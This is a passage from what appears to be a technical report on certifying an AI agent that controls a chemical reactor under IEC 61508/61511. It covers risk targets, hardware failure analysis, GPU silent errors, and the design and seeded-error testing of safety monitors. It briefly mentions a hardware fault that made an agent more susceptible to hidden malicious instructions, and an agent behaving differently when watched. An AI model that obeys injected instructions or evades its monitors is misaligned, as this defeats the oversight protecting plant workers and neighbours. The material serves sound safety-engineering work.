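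HSE accepts that the operator's failure probability may be as low as 0.01 if exceptional care is taken over alarms, instructions and training. The trip would then face 0.02 demands a year and could return to SIL 2. But once a plant claims a failure probability below 0.1, the alarm system and its operator count as a safety-related system and need their own SIL, so part of the certification work would move from the trip to the control room.

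### Choosing the tolerable frequency

The figure of 0.0001 a year was an assumption that somebody has to justify. Marszal explains that some countries set numerical limits on fatal risks to people outside a plant, while the United States leaves the decision to companies.

In Britain, the owner has to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be disproportionate to the risk it removes. English law requires this, and HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a system achieves it (Ladkin, 2008). Under ALARP, meeting the target of 0.0001 would not be enough if a cheap interlock on the stirrer could prevent one of the agent's more common mistakes.

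Other principles compare the new system with the old one. French railways have traditionally required a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A common proposal for automated driving is that software should be safer than a human on balance, so a large reduction in one kind of accident can make up for an increase in another.

These principles can conflict when an agent replaces a person. Suppose the reactor's operators make three dangerous mistakes in ten years, all slow enough to develop that people have time to leave. The agent makes two, but one causes a sudden release, which the operators never did. If the accidents are equally severe, the agent is better on balance. It also passes the comparison with the existing system if the regulator looks at the total, but fails if the regulator compares each hazard separately. Whichever comparison the regulator uses, ALARP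 also requires the owner to look for an affordable way to prevent the sudden release.

A fair comparison must also include everything the person did, because an agent could run the feed better than the operator and still leave the plant less safe if nobody takes over the operator's other tasks. Suppose equipment faults upset the reactor once every two years, and the operator deals with nine out of ten upsets before the trip has to act. These faults then place one demand on the trip every 20 years, so it needs a PFDavg of 0.002, which is SIL 2. If the agent replaces the operator and nobody answers the alarms, the faults place one demand on the trip every two years, so it needs a PFDavg of 0.0002, which is SIL 3.

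The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk. ALARP guidance from UKOPA (2025), the British association of pipeline operators, gives the example of a site that stores less of a dangerous substance and relies on frequent tanker deliveries. The company must take account of the added risk to people along the route, as far as it controls that risk. Similarly, an agent that lets staff leave the reactor building makes them safer, but a leak that nobody is there to notice could reach the neighbours. The guidance also treats any relaxation of existing safety measures as exceptional, so a good record would not normally justify removing an alarm.

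The reactor lacks a good human baseline, so a fixed upper limit combined with ALARP is easier to apply than a comparison with a human. The comparison is still a useful additional check, particularly for finding protective work that would stop if the operator were removed.

### Thresholds for general-purpose AI

Some proposals for governing general-purpose AI would limit the probability of large-scale disasters that a model might cause, or the expected number of deaths from them. Such a limit could not simply replace the reactor's target, because it covers all uses of a model, while the target covers one hazard at one plant.

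For example, if 10,000 reactors ran on the same model and each met its limit of 0.0001 a year, together they would have about one fatal release a year. Limiting the model to one such release in 100 years would lower each reactor's limit to 0.000001 a year. Even at the lowest failure rate allowed for the agent, each trip would then need a PFDavg of about 0.000011, near the strictest end of the SIL 4 range. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 tells plants to avoid SIL 4 functions where reasonably practicable, because that performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

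AI developers more often use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. These thresholds don't give a frequency of dangerous actions, so engineers can't use them to calculate a target for the trip.

Plant-by-plant targets are calculated for each plant in isolation, so they miss the risk that a faulty update could cause the same dangerous command at thousands of reactors in the same week. A limit for the model across all plants would address this risk. Installing updates at a few plants first would reduce it more directly than requiring a SIL 4 trip at every plant.

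## Calculating failure rates and diagnostic coverage for the hardware

Once the trip has a numerical target, engineers have to show that the hardware meets it. For random hardware failures, they can use an established method called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). It applies to AI systems almost unchanged, because a chip that runs a language model wears out like any other chip. The hard part is getting reliable data about AI chips.

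### From a parts list to a failure rate

In one channel of the trip's logic solver, an input circuit reads the transmitter, a processor compares the reading with the limit, and an output switch supplies the current that holds the feed valve open. When the switch cuts the current, a spring shuts the valve.

Engineers list the parts and the ways each can fail, then give each part a failure rate, usually in failures per billion hours, and divide that rate among its failure modes. The worksheet in O'Reilly's *Assessing Safe Failure Fraction and Diagnostic Coverage* multiplies a part's total rate by the hazardous mode's share of failures. For example, if the output switch fails 200 times per billion hours and half of those failures are short circuits, short circuits contribute 100 failures per billion hours.

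The engineers then decide how each failure would affect the safety function. A switch that fails open shuts the valve, which is safe, but a shorted switch holds it open regardless of the processor's command, which is dangerous. The engineers credit each automatic diagnostic with the share of the dangerous failure rate it detects. For example, the processor can briefly interrupt the current to check that the switch still responds. Finally, the engineers add up the columns. The rates below are invented and given in failures per billion hours.

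| Part | Safe | Dangerous | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 300 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Input circuit | 200 | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| Processor and memory | 400 | 600 | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| Output switch | 100 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Whole channel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

The output switch causes 10% of the dangerous failures but 40% of those the diagnostics miss, so a better test of the switch would help most.

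If staff inspect the channel once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a hidden failure lasts half a year on average before they find it:

PFDavg = 0.0000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00044

This assumes that the inspection finds every hidden failure and that staff quickly repair the failures that the diagnostics report.

The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

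safe failure fraction = (1,000 + 900) ÷ 2,000 = 95%

Some failures have no effect on the safety function, and a designer could inflate the safe failure fraction by counting them as safe. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the 2010 edition emphasises that only failures that force a safe state count as safe. The power-supply example in Electronic Design's *Know Your Safety Application Notes (Part 2)* therefore lists no-effect failures separately. The power supply's diagnostics detect 60% of short circuits in one resistor and none of the dangerous failures of one chip, and its safe failure fraction is 76.94%.

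### Why a single channel is limited to SIL 2

The channel's PFDavg of 0.00044 is in the SIL 3 band, but the channel can support only a SIL 2 function because IEC 61508 also sets architectural constraints. These limit the SIL according to the safe failure fraction, the number of failures the hardware can tolerate and the complexity of the parts.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, explain how engineers judge complexity. A part is type A if they know all its failure modes, can fully determine how it behaves with a fault, and have enough failure data to support the claimed rates. Otherwise it is type B, as a programmable processor usually is. The limits for type B are:

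| Safe failure fraction | One channel | Two channels, either of which can trip | Three channels, any of which can trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A single type A channel with the same 95% could support SIL 3.

The standard applies both tests so that designers cannot justify too simple an architecture with overly optimistic failure rates. If the true rates were ten times those in the worksheet, the PFDavg would be 0.0044 and the channel would fall to SIL 2. The safe failure fraction is a ratio, so it would still be 95%, and the architectural limit would already have prevented a SIL 3 claim. But the ratio alone would not show that the channel failed ten times as often, so the standard also requires the PFDavg.

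Lundteigen and Rausand question whether the safe failure fraction is a good measure and ask what the table is based on. Their doubt is reasonable, because a designer could raise the fraction to 99% and qualify the single channel for SIL 3 by adding parts with 8,000 safe failures per billion hours. The channel would still have 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, and the plant would have many more false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand still consider the constraints useful for preserving good practice.

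Developers can take a second route that avoids the safe failure fraction but requires extensive field data and a statement of how confident they are in the failure rates. This route would be difficult for an AI accelerator, a chip that performs many of a neural network's calculations at once. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 GPUs and found little information about how the hardware outside the memory recovers from failures. An assessor would almost certainly treat an AI accelerator as type B.

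### Common-cause failures

A second channel would raise the architectural limit to SIL 3. If the two channels failed independently and either could shut the valve, their PFDavg would be:

PFDavg = (0.0000001 × 8,760)² ÷ 3 = 0.00000026

That is about 1,700 times better than one channel. But overheating, a surge in a shared power supply or a mistake during maintenance can disable both. Engineers call these common-cause failures and estimate the share of a channel's failures that would affect both channels, known as the beta factor. If the beta factor is 5%, common causes alone contribute:

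0.05 × 0.00044 = 0.000022

The second channel then lowers the PFDavg by a factor of only about 20. A third identical channel would hardly help, since the same causes could disable all three.

The new edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on common-cause failures and on diagnostic functions, according to the project entry for Part 2 from IEC (2026). The draft guidance in iTeh's *prEN IEC 61508-6:2025* (2025) adds a way to estimate the beta factor for complex semiconductors and gives examples of how to account for failures of the diagnostics themselves.

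Two accelerators in the same server share power and cooling, so a developer cannot simply assume a low beta factor. If they run the same model, they may also output the same wrong decision when neither has a hardware fault, which the hardware beta factor does not cover.

### The targets in ISO 26262

Car makers also use FMEDA, as Battikha and Smith explain in *Push Button FMEDAs for Automotive Safety*, but ISO 26262 judges the result by three measures. The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that comes from faults that could not cause a hazard by themselves. The latent fault metric concerns faults that become dangerous only in combination with another fault. For example, if the circuit that detects a frozen camera picture breaks, the shuttle still drives safely, but a later camera failure would go undetected. The third measure is the overall rate of random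 hardware failures that lead to the hazard.

The first two columns of targets below match the defaults in Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics*. ISO 26262 sets no numerical targets for ASIL A.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Overall failure rate, per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 100 |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 100 |
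| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10 |

If the trip's channel were part of a car and each of its dangerous undetected failures could cause the hazard, its single-point fault metric would be 95%. That is enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. Its overall rate of 100 would narrowly miss the target for both levels, which is a rate below 100.

### Silent errors in AI accelerators

Silent data corruption in an accelerator is harder to detect than a crash, because the chip produces a wrong result without any error signal. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, which repair a single flipped bit and detect two, but these codes do not check the chip's arithmetic.

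The best field data come from companies that train large models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of checked training runs at ByteDance, or about 510 incidents per billion GPU-hours. Meta's figures, quoted in *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), give a similar rate of about 315 per billion GPU-hours. Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and attributed about 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption.

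Suppose the reactor's agent runs on a server with eight GPUs. At the ByteDance rate, the server would have a silent corruption about once in 28 years. That is 0.036 a year, less than half of the 0.0876 dangerous failures a year that engineers must assume for any ordinary controller. Many corruptions would not lead to a dangerous command, although that rate also omits any that nobody found. For an agent outside the trip, wrong decisions on healthy hardware are therefore likely to be the larger problem. The same rate would matter much more inside the trip, where even one GPU would have five times the dangerous undetected failure rate of the example channel if every corruption were dangerous.

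Diagnostics for these faults are weak. Lei and colleagues reported that offline test suites catch about 70% of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60%. Both groups worked with ByteDance's GPUs, so the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the tests and the faults in the sample. Both figures are based on counts of defective chips rather than failure rates, so neither is a true diagnostic coverage, but they give a developer no basis for claiming 90% coverage.

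Faulty GPUs can pass a test because many fail only on certain numbers, and not every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went visibly wrong. An annual inspection that ran this job once would probably miss the fault, but the PFDavg formula assumes that the inspection would find it.

Ageing also breaks the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, tests before deployment caught only a quarter, and about 40% first showed errors around a year after deployment. Once a GPU began to produce errors, it usually produced more over time. The sample is small, and the GPUs were used for training, which works them very hard. Still, a developer who assumes a constant failure rate should check when wear begins and replace chips before then. Two accelerators of the same age and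 workload may also start to fail at about the same time, which would raise the beta factor.

Checks during operation look more promising. One method adds up each row of a matrix multiplication's result and compares the totals with totals calculated from the inputs, which takes less computation than repeating the multiplication. Ordinary rounding can cause false alarms, so the ByteDance system repeats suspicious calculations before reporting a fault. It slowed training by 0.86% and caught 18 of the 19 incidents known to have occurred after its deployment. Its coverage could be much lower if there were other incidents that both it and the other detection methods missed. A developer would also need to test such a check on the agent's own workload, because running a trained model uses the chip differently from training it.

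### What injected faults do to a model

Real faults are too rare to study quickly, so researchers also create them on purpose. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs. About 28,000 cases ended in a reported error or a hang, and about 25,000 in silent corruption. The chip's own mechanisms and a simple timeout would have caught about 53% of the cases that had any effect, which is below the lowest grade of diagnostic coverage. These cases are not weighted by how often each fault occurs, so 53% is only a rough indication.

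Many programs check for infinite values or results that are not numbers, but these made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values in the simulations. About half had become zero, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied temporary faults instead. They flipped bits in the instructions of six small language models running on a real GPU. A single flip had no effect on the output in 78.3% of runs on average. With eight flips, only 14.4% of runs were unaffected.

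Most single bit flips do no harm. The low-order bits hold a number's fine detail, so flipping one might change 0.2 by less than a millionth. Because the model rescales its intermediate values and usually chooses the word with the highest score, such a small change rarely alters its choice. Other bits hold the number's size. In one of the experiments, a single flip turned about 0.2 into a number with 38 digits, and the error spread through the later calculations. Flips of the most significant of these bits caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs on some models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

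A developer could inflate a coverage claim by counting harmless flips as successes. In a separate experiment, with 3,000 single-flip runs on each model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors, or about 11 per 1,000 runs. Combined with the average above, this means that out of 1,000 flips, roughly 783 would have no effect, 206 would cause crashes and 11 would cause silent errors. Counting both the harmless flips and the crashes as successes gives 989 out of 1,000, or almost 99%. If the harmless flips are excluded, crashes make up 206 of the remaining 217, or 95%, and this counts as coverage only if a crash reliably puts the plant in a safe state.

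The rates also differed between models and between tasks, so a model update could change the coverage on the same chip. A coverage claim should therefore name the chip, the model and the task. An assessor should also check whether the injected faults resemble real ones. In the gate-level simulations, fewer than 40% of the corrupted values with flipped bits had only one flipped bit, and the bits that hold a number's size were the least affected. Injecting random single-bit flips may therefore exaggerate some errors and miss others.

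Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied how hardware faults affect an agent's actions. In each faulty run they flipped two bits in one of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. The study covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, including runs without faults for comparison. On smart-home tasks, the share of correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

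When a fault led to a badly formed command, the agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, depending on the model, for example by noticing that nothing had happened and trying again. They never recovered when a fault made the model repeat one piece of text until it reached its output limit. A conventional program can detect both errors fairly easily. In a few runs, however, the agent wrote fluently and issued a valid command with a wrong number in it, which would be harder for such a program to detect. In the reactor, the wrong number could be a feed rate that is permitted but dangerous.

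One fault made an agent more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the text it read, without lowering its score on ordinary tasks. The researchers chose a fault that had already let such an attack succeed and tested the damaged model on a whole set of tasks. The attacks succeeded in 43% of cases, up from 31%, while the score on ordinary tasks rose from 56% to 58%. This fault was unusual, because random faults as a whole barely changed the attack success rate. But it shows that a routine performance test cannot replace a hardware check. The weights of a frozen model should never change, so a developer can regularly compare a checksum of the weights in memory with a stored value. This would catch damaged weights but not arithmetic errors.

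### Hardware evidence and the agent's decisions

IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, which BSI published for comment, allows the SIL concept for hardware that runs software of any technology class. A developer could therefore seek a SIL 2 assessment of the computer that runs a class III agent. The assessment would cover the computer's random failures and how its makers designed it.

None of this evidence shows whether the agent's decisions are right. The designer still needs a monitor for that.

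A developer can seldom complete even the hardware analysis for a model that runs in a supplier's cloud. Suppliers rarely provide failure rates, diagnostic coverage or beta factors for their machines, and they may move the model to a different type of accelerator without telling the customer. They are more likely to offer an availability figure, which measures outages but not wrong answers. In the study by Cui and colleagues, each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about 44 hours a year.

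The reactor's owner could run the model on a local computer with known hardware, or keep the cloud model and claim nothing for its hardware. With a cloud model, the local control system must keep the plant safe when the connection fails. In either case, engineers can do a full FMEDA on the trip's hardware because they know every part in it.

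## Building a monitor and measuring what it catches

The designers of the reactor's monitor must decide how it will check the agent's commands and what it will do when it finds a dangerous one. The assessor then needs evidence of the monitor's error detection rate, which is the share of dangerous decisions it catches in time.

TR 5469 favors designing a system to tolerate the AI's failures over relying only on better AI. It describes three arrangements: a simple backup that takes over, a supervisor that confines the AI to safe actions, and several models whose outputs the system compares. Designers can combine these arrangements.

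### Switching to a simple fallback

When a monitor detects trouble, it can hand control to something simpler, such as a conventional controller or a switch that cuts the power. In the reactor, the fallback could close the feed valve, keep the stirrer and the cooling water running, and alert an operator. This arrangement suits equipment that conventional controls can easily bring to a safe state.

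The monitor can check the model's inputs or its outputs. An input check looks for situations unlike those in the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution inputs. According to TR 5469, simple limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when a model has many inputs. For example, a high temperature and a nearly full vessel may each be common in the plant's records but never occur together. An output check looks for bad commands, whatever caused them. A monitor can also use the model's own confidence, but models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

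Even a correct alarm can come too late. Once too much of the second ingredient has built up in the vessel, closing the feed valve will not stop the reaction. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to bring the reactor to a safe state.

*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design for agents that respond to faults in process plants, and it includes such a deadline. The software simulates the agent's proposed actions and sends unsafe plans back for revision. If there is no safe plan by the deadline, the plant's safety system takes control.

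Sometimes no safe plan exists. *OperAItor* (2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a distillation section and 11 independent safety functions. In four scenarios where a condenser lost its cooling, an analysis of the agent's possible single actions found none that would recover the plant. Even a perfect monitor could only have rejected all of these actions, so the plant would still have needed its safety functions.

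### Confining the agent to safe actions

A supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, lets the AI choose freely within limits. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes one for a language-model agent that runs an air-drying plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. Every setpoint change passes through the same fixed program, which checks whether the agent may change that setpoint, whether the value is in the permitted range and whether a person has written to the plant recently. Engineers can test a program like this with ordinary methods.

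This arrangement works well when the designers can write down what is safe. If they set the limits too tightly, the agent does little more than follow the limiter, and its benefit is lost. If the limits don't account for the state of the plant, they let dangerous commands through, such as starting the feed while the stirrer is stopped.

Limits also have to allow for delay, because a command that looks harmless now may make an accident unavoidable ten minutes later. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, a mathematical method for finding a set of states that a conventional controller can keep the plant in. The supervisor intervenes before the plant leaves that set. The sets are usually conservative, and the calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' model of the reactor.

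Another approach is to simulate each command before carrying it out. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), an agent proposes setpoints for a simulated distillation process, and a gate outside the language model tries each proposal on a copy of the simulation. The safety argument depends on the gate, not the language model. In a benchmark, the copy can match the simulated plant exactly, but a real reactor may have a fouled cooling jacket or a mislabelled ingredient that its simulator doesn't account for. The simulator would then miss any danger that results.

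### Comparing several models

A system can also run several models and act only on a command that most of them choose. This suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as choosing among the reactor's twelve approved valve sequences. It is harder to apply to free-form plans, because two sound plans can differ in many details.

Suppose each of three models chooses a wrong sequence in 1% of decisions. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on the same decision about once in 3,400 decisions. But if a tenth of each model's errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share, the vote will be wrong at least once in 1,000 decisions.

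TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, such as using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. A developer who relies on redundancy has to show that the models do not fail together. The owner of a chemical plant can choose different sensors but usually cannot influence the training data of commercial language models, so it would be hard to show that the models fail independently.

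### The three-layer proposal

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers:

- The user layer checks the plan against instructions and rules before the agent acts. In the reactor, it would check that the plan follows the recipe.
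- The operational layer checks that current conditions are among those for which the system has approval. It would check that the stirrer is turning and the instruments are working.
- The functional layer enforces physical limits while the plan runs. It would keep the temperature and the feed rate within a safe range.

Each layer has a contract, which states what the layer assumes and the probability with which it then guarantees a certain property. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

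probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, all three work with probability at least 0.97. Each layer fails 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, even if the failures are related. The plan is safe only if all three work, because each layer covers a different danger and does not back up the others.

A guarantee of 0.97 is weak by the standards of functional safety. If it applied to each batch, it would allow 4.7 unsafe batches a year out of 156. To match the 0.0876 dangerous failures a year that engineers must assume for an ordinary controller, each layer would have to hold with a probability of about 0.9998. In an illustrative care robot example, Bensalem and colleagues use layer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which together guarantee only 0.77.

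They also give a tighter bound, which adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. A developer should not use it, because it is not a true lower bound. It leaves out the correction for all three layers failing together, so it can be too high. In the care-robot example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826 from the same figures.

Measuring the probabilities is the larger difficulty. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply directly. The uncertainties in the three estimates also add up, and a new model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their formulas are a target for certification and not yet usable certificates.

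They identify two further open problems. The first is gradual change in the plant or in the kinds of plan the agent writes. Under an ordinary contract, a small breach of the assumption voids the whole guarantee. They would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the breach, but nobody has a good measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. The second is systems with several agents, where one agent can mislead another through messages that contain no malicious instruction.

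The claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, because under the paper's argument a single program that made all three checks at the right times would count as three hidden layers. The division is still useful to an assessor, who can ask for separate evidence on the plan, the state of the plant and the control of the process.

### Why diagnostic coverage does not carry over

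A monitor plays a similar part in the design to a diagnostic mechanism under ISO 26262, but developers cannot calculate its coverage in the same way. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor can provide the diagnostic coverage the standard requires when an AI component fails without warning.

Engineers could calculate the coverage of the trip's example channel because they had a list of failure modes with a rate for each. No such list exists for an agent's decisions. The rates would depend on the plant, the messages the agent reads and the version of the model. Without a total rate of dangerous decisions, nobody can calculate the share that the monitor detects.

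The monitor's records do not fill the gap, because they show only the errors it caught. *CUBICS* (2026) adds that monitors typically report whether something has broken a constraint, without estimating the probability of failure.

Developers of perception systems, such as pedestrian detectors, also need to know which errors affect safety. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the effect of perception errors on the safety of a whole system as an unsolved problem. This is easier for the reactor, because engineers can simulate how a wrong valve command changes the pressure.

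### Testing the monitor with seeded errors

Developers can instead measure the error detection rate with seeded errors. They send the monitor commands they know to be dangerous, as if the agent had issued them, and count how many it catches in time.

Suppose the monitor catches all of 29 seeded errors. If its true detection rate were only 90%, it would do this less than 5% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is 0.047. The developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%. For other rates, the number of seeded errors is:

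number needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(detection rate), rounded up

| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The developers have to choose the number of tests in advance, because otherwise they could keep testing until they got a long enough run of successes. If they improve the monitor after a miss, they need to test it on new seeded errors, because the improved version may catch only the old ones.

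Detecting an error counts as a catch only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the reactor can tolerate an excessive feed rate for 60 seconds and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. An alarm after 50 seconds is then a miss, even though the monitor recognised the error. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of IEC 61511-1, applies the same principle to safety functions. Their specification must state a response time short enough to reach a safe state within the time the process allows.

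Published scores often use looser rules. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as caught if the monitor intervenes at least once before the run ends. That rule would count an alarm raised after the dangerous step, or a false alarm raised before it. An assessor should therefore ask for the time of each alarm as well as the number of runs caught.

The sample sizes in the table are also valid only if the seeded errors resemble the agent's real ones. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of excessive feed rates but only 20% of commands that are dangerous because of the state of the plant, such as starting the feed while the stirrer is stopped. If 90% of the seeded errors are excessive feed rates, the measured detection rate will be about 91%. If the agent's real errors are split evenly between the two kinds, the true rate is about 60%. With two dangerous commands a year, the monitor would miss about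 0.8 a year instead of the 0.18 expected from the test.

The best source of seeded errors is a record of the agent's own mistakes in a simulator. Developers can add cases from the hazard analysis and from incidents at similar plants. The errors also need to vary, because 29 feed rates that differ by a litre an hour amount to little more than one test. It is safer to report the detection rate separately for each kind of dangerous action. Testing each of the six kinds in the earlier hazard table 29 times would take 174 seeded errors.

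TR 5469 suggests including rare but severe events more often in test data, in proportion to their risk. This is a sensible way to find serious weaknesses, but it gives severe errors extra weight in the resulting percentage. The developers would have to remove that weighting before using the percentage to calculate how many dangerous commands get past the monitor.

The assumption of a fixed detection rate fails if an agent behaves differently when it is being watched, because its mistakes in tests may not resemble those in service.

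### How much credit the reactor's monitor can earn

If the agent issues two dangerous commands a year, a monitor that catches 90% of them leaves 0.2 a year. The trip then needs SIL 3, as it did when an operator caught 90%. A monitor that catches 99% would leave only 0.02 a year, and a SIL 2 trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 would be enough.

More testing alone would not let the plant claim the second result, because IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a factor of 10, and that limit applies to the monitor too. For a higher factor, the standard requires the owner to design and manage the monitor as a safety system. If a developer seeded 299 errors and an uncertified monitor caught them all, the developer would have good evidence of a 99% detection rate, but the plant could still claim only a factor of 10.

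The rule refers to the basic process control system, but an owner would gain little by running the monitor on a separate computer, because a monitor credited with a factor above 10 would need its own SIL, like the operator's alarm system.

If the control system causes the dangerous event, IEC 61511 also lets the plant claim such credit for only one further layer of protection in that system. This limit applies when an agent causes the event by issuing commands through the control system. The owner could therefore count either the monitor or an operator's response to an alarm from the control system, but not both.

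Ed Marszal of Kenexis explains that to claim even a factor of 10, the plant must document and test the protection, secure it against tampering and control changes to it. As a rule of thumb, two functions in the same control system should share only its processor, with separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. A monitor that reads the agent's pressure transmitter and closes the agent's feed valve would break this rule. A standby copy of the controller isn't independent either, because it takes over only if diagnostics detect that the first one has failed.

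The monitor's hardware can fail too. If the hardware is unavailable for 2% of dangerous commands, the monitor must recognise 91.8% of the rest to catch 90% overall. Showing that rate in a test with no misses takes 36 seeded errors, instead of the 29 needed to show 90%.

To be credited with more than a factor of 10, the monitor should be as simple as possible. An assessor can use existing methods to judge a short program of fixed rules, although the developers still need to test it with seeded errors to show that it detects the agent's mistakes. A monitor built on a language model would face the same obstacles to certification as the agent.

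Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) likewise argues that the part of a monitor that enforces safety must remain formal, meaning it works from precise logical rules. Language models could help write the rules or predict what may happen next, but the monitor would discard predictions it could not verify. Ferrando also warns that querying a language model may take too long for a system that must react in real time.

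People would still have to check any rules that a language model wrote, because a monitor could apply a wrong rule perfectly and still allow the accident that the rule was meant to prevent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations followed the language's grammar in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%.

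### What studies of agent monitors have measured

Most published tests involve agents that use computers, write code or plan household tasks. *OSGuard* (2026) tests monitors on individual actions by computer-using agents. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) quotes an earlier result for monitors that apply formal rules to records of an agent's actions. The table compares these results with one from the review by Dantas and colleagues.

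| Monitor | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to act as a monitor | 48% of unsafe actions | 23% of its alarms | *OSGuard* |
| DeAction, a specialised monitor | 21% of unsafe actions | 18% of its alarms | *OSGuard* |
| Formal rules applied to recorded runs | Most attacks | 29.3% of harmless runs | *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* |
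| Language models that review plans for physical tasks | Up to 90% | None in the best case | Dantas and colleagues |

Rules written for a particular task have done better. Dantas and colleagues report that one such system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents in physical settings. Another system, ProbGuard, which estimates where an agent's behaviour is heading, reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%. In driving tests, it gave warnings with no false alarms up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. That would be early enough for many valves, but it is the longest warning time, and the average could be much shorter.

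These results do not give the reactor's designers a detection rate they can use. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas. The scores also depend heavily on the test cases. *NEXUS* (2026) reports a monitor's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of dangerous cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The monitor scored 0.949 on 128 artificial cases written for the study and 0.861 on an outside benchmark. On the artificial cases, it also had to allow the action, block it, ask for confirmation or ask for a revision, and it chose correctly only 64% of the time, so recognising a problem did not always lead to the right response.

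Monitors designed to judge text content also generally perform poorly when safety depends on how an agent uses tools over several steps, according to *StepGuard* (2026). The study's own monitor judged individual steps with 84.8% accuracy. That figure combines safe and unsafe steps, so it doesn't measure the share of unsafe steps the monitor caught.

Improving an agent can make its monitor perform worse. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that mainly detected failed tool calls. At first, 85% of the alarms from its most useful check were on tasks the agent got wrong, while the agent got 56% of all tasks wrong. When the researchers gave the agent a description of the inputs each tool expected, most of the badly formed calls disappeared, and the monitor then did worse than random alarms would have. The reactor's developers should therefore repeat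 the seeded tests after improving the agent, because the remaining errors may be the ones the monitor is least able to detect.

There is less evidence about detecting unfamiliar situations. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading language models, without a dedicated detector, failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their assigned task. When the testers disguised the requests, the models missed 70.72%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses vision-based aircraft landing as its example, warns that separate research communities have developed different kinds of monitor, each covering only part of the risk. An input detector, for instance, would miss a bad decision in a familiar situation.

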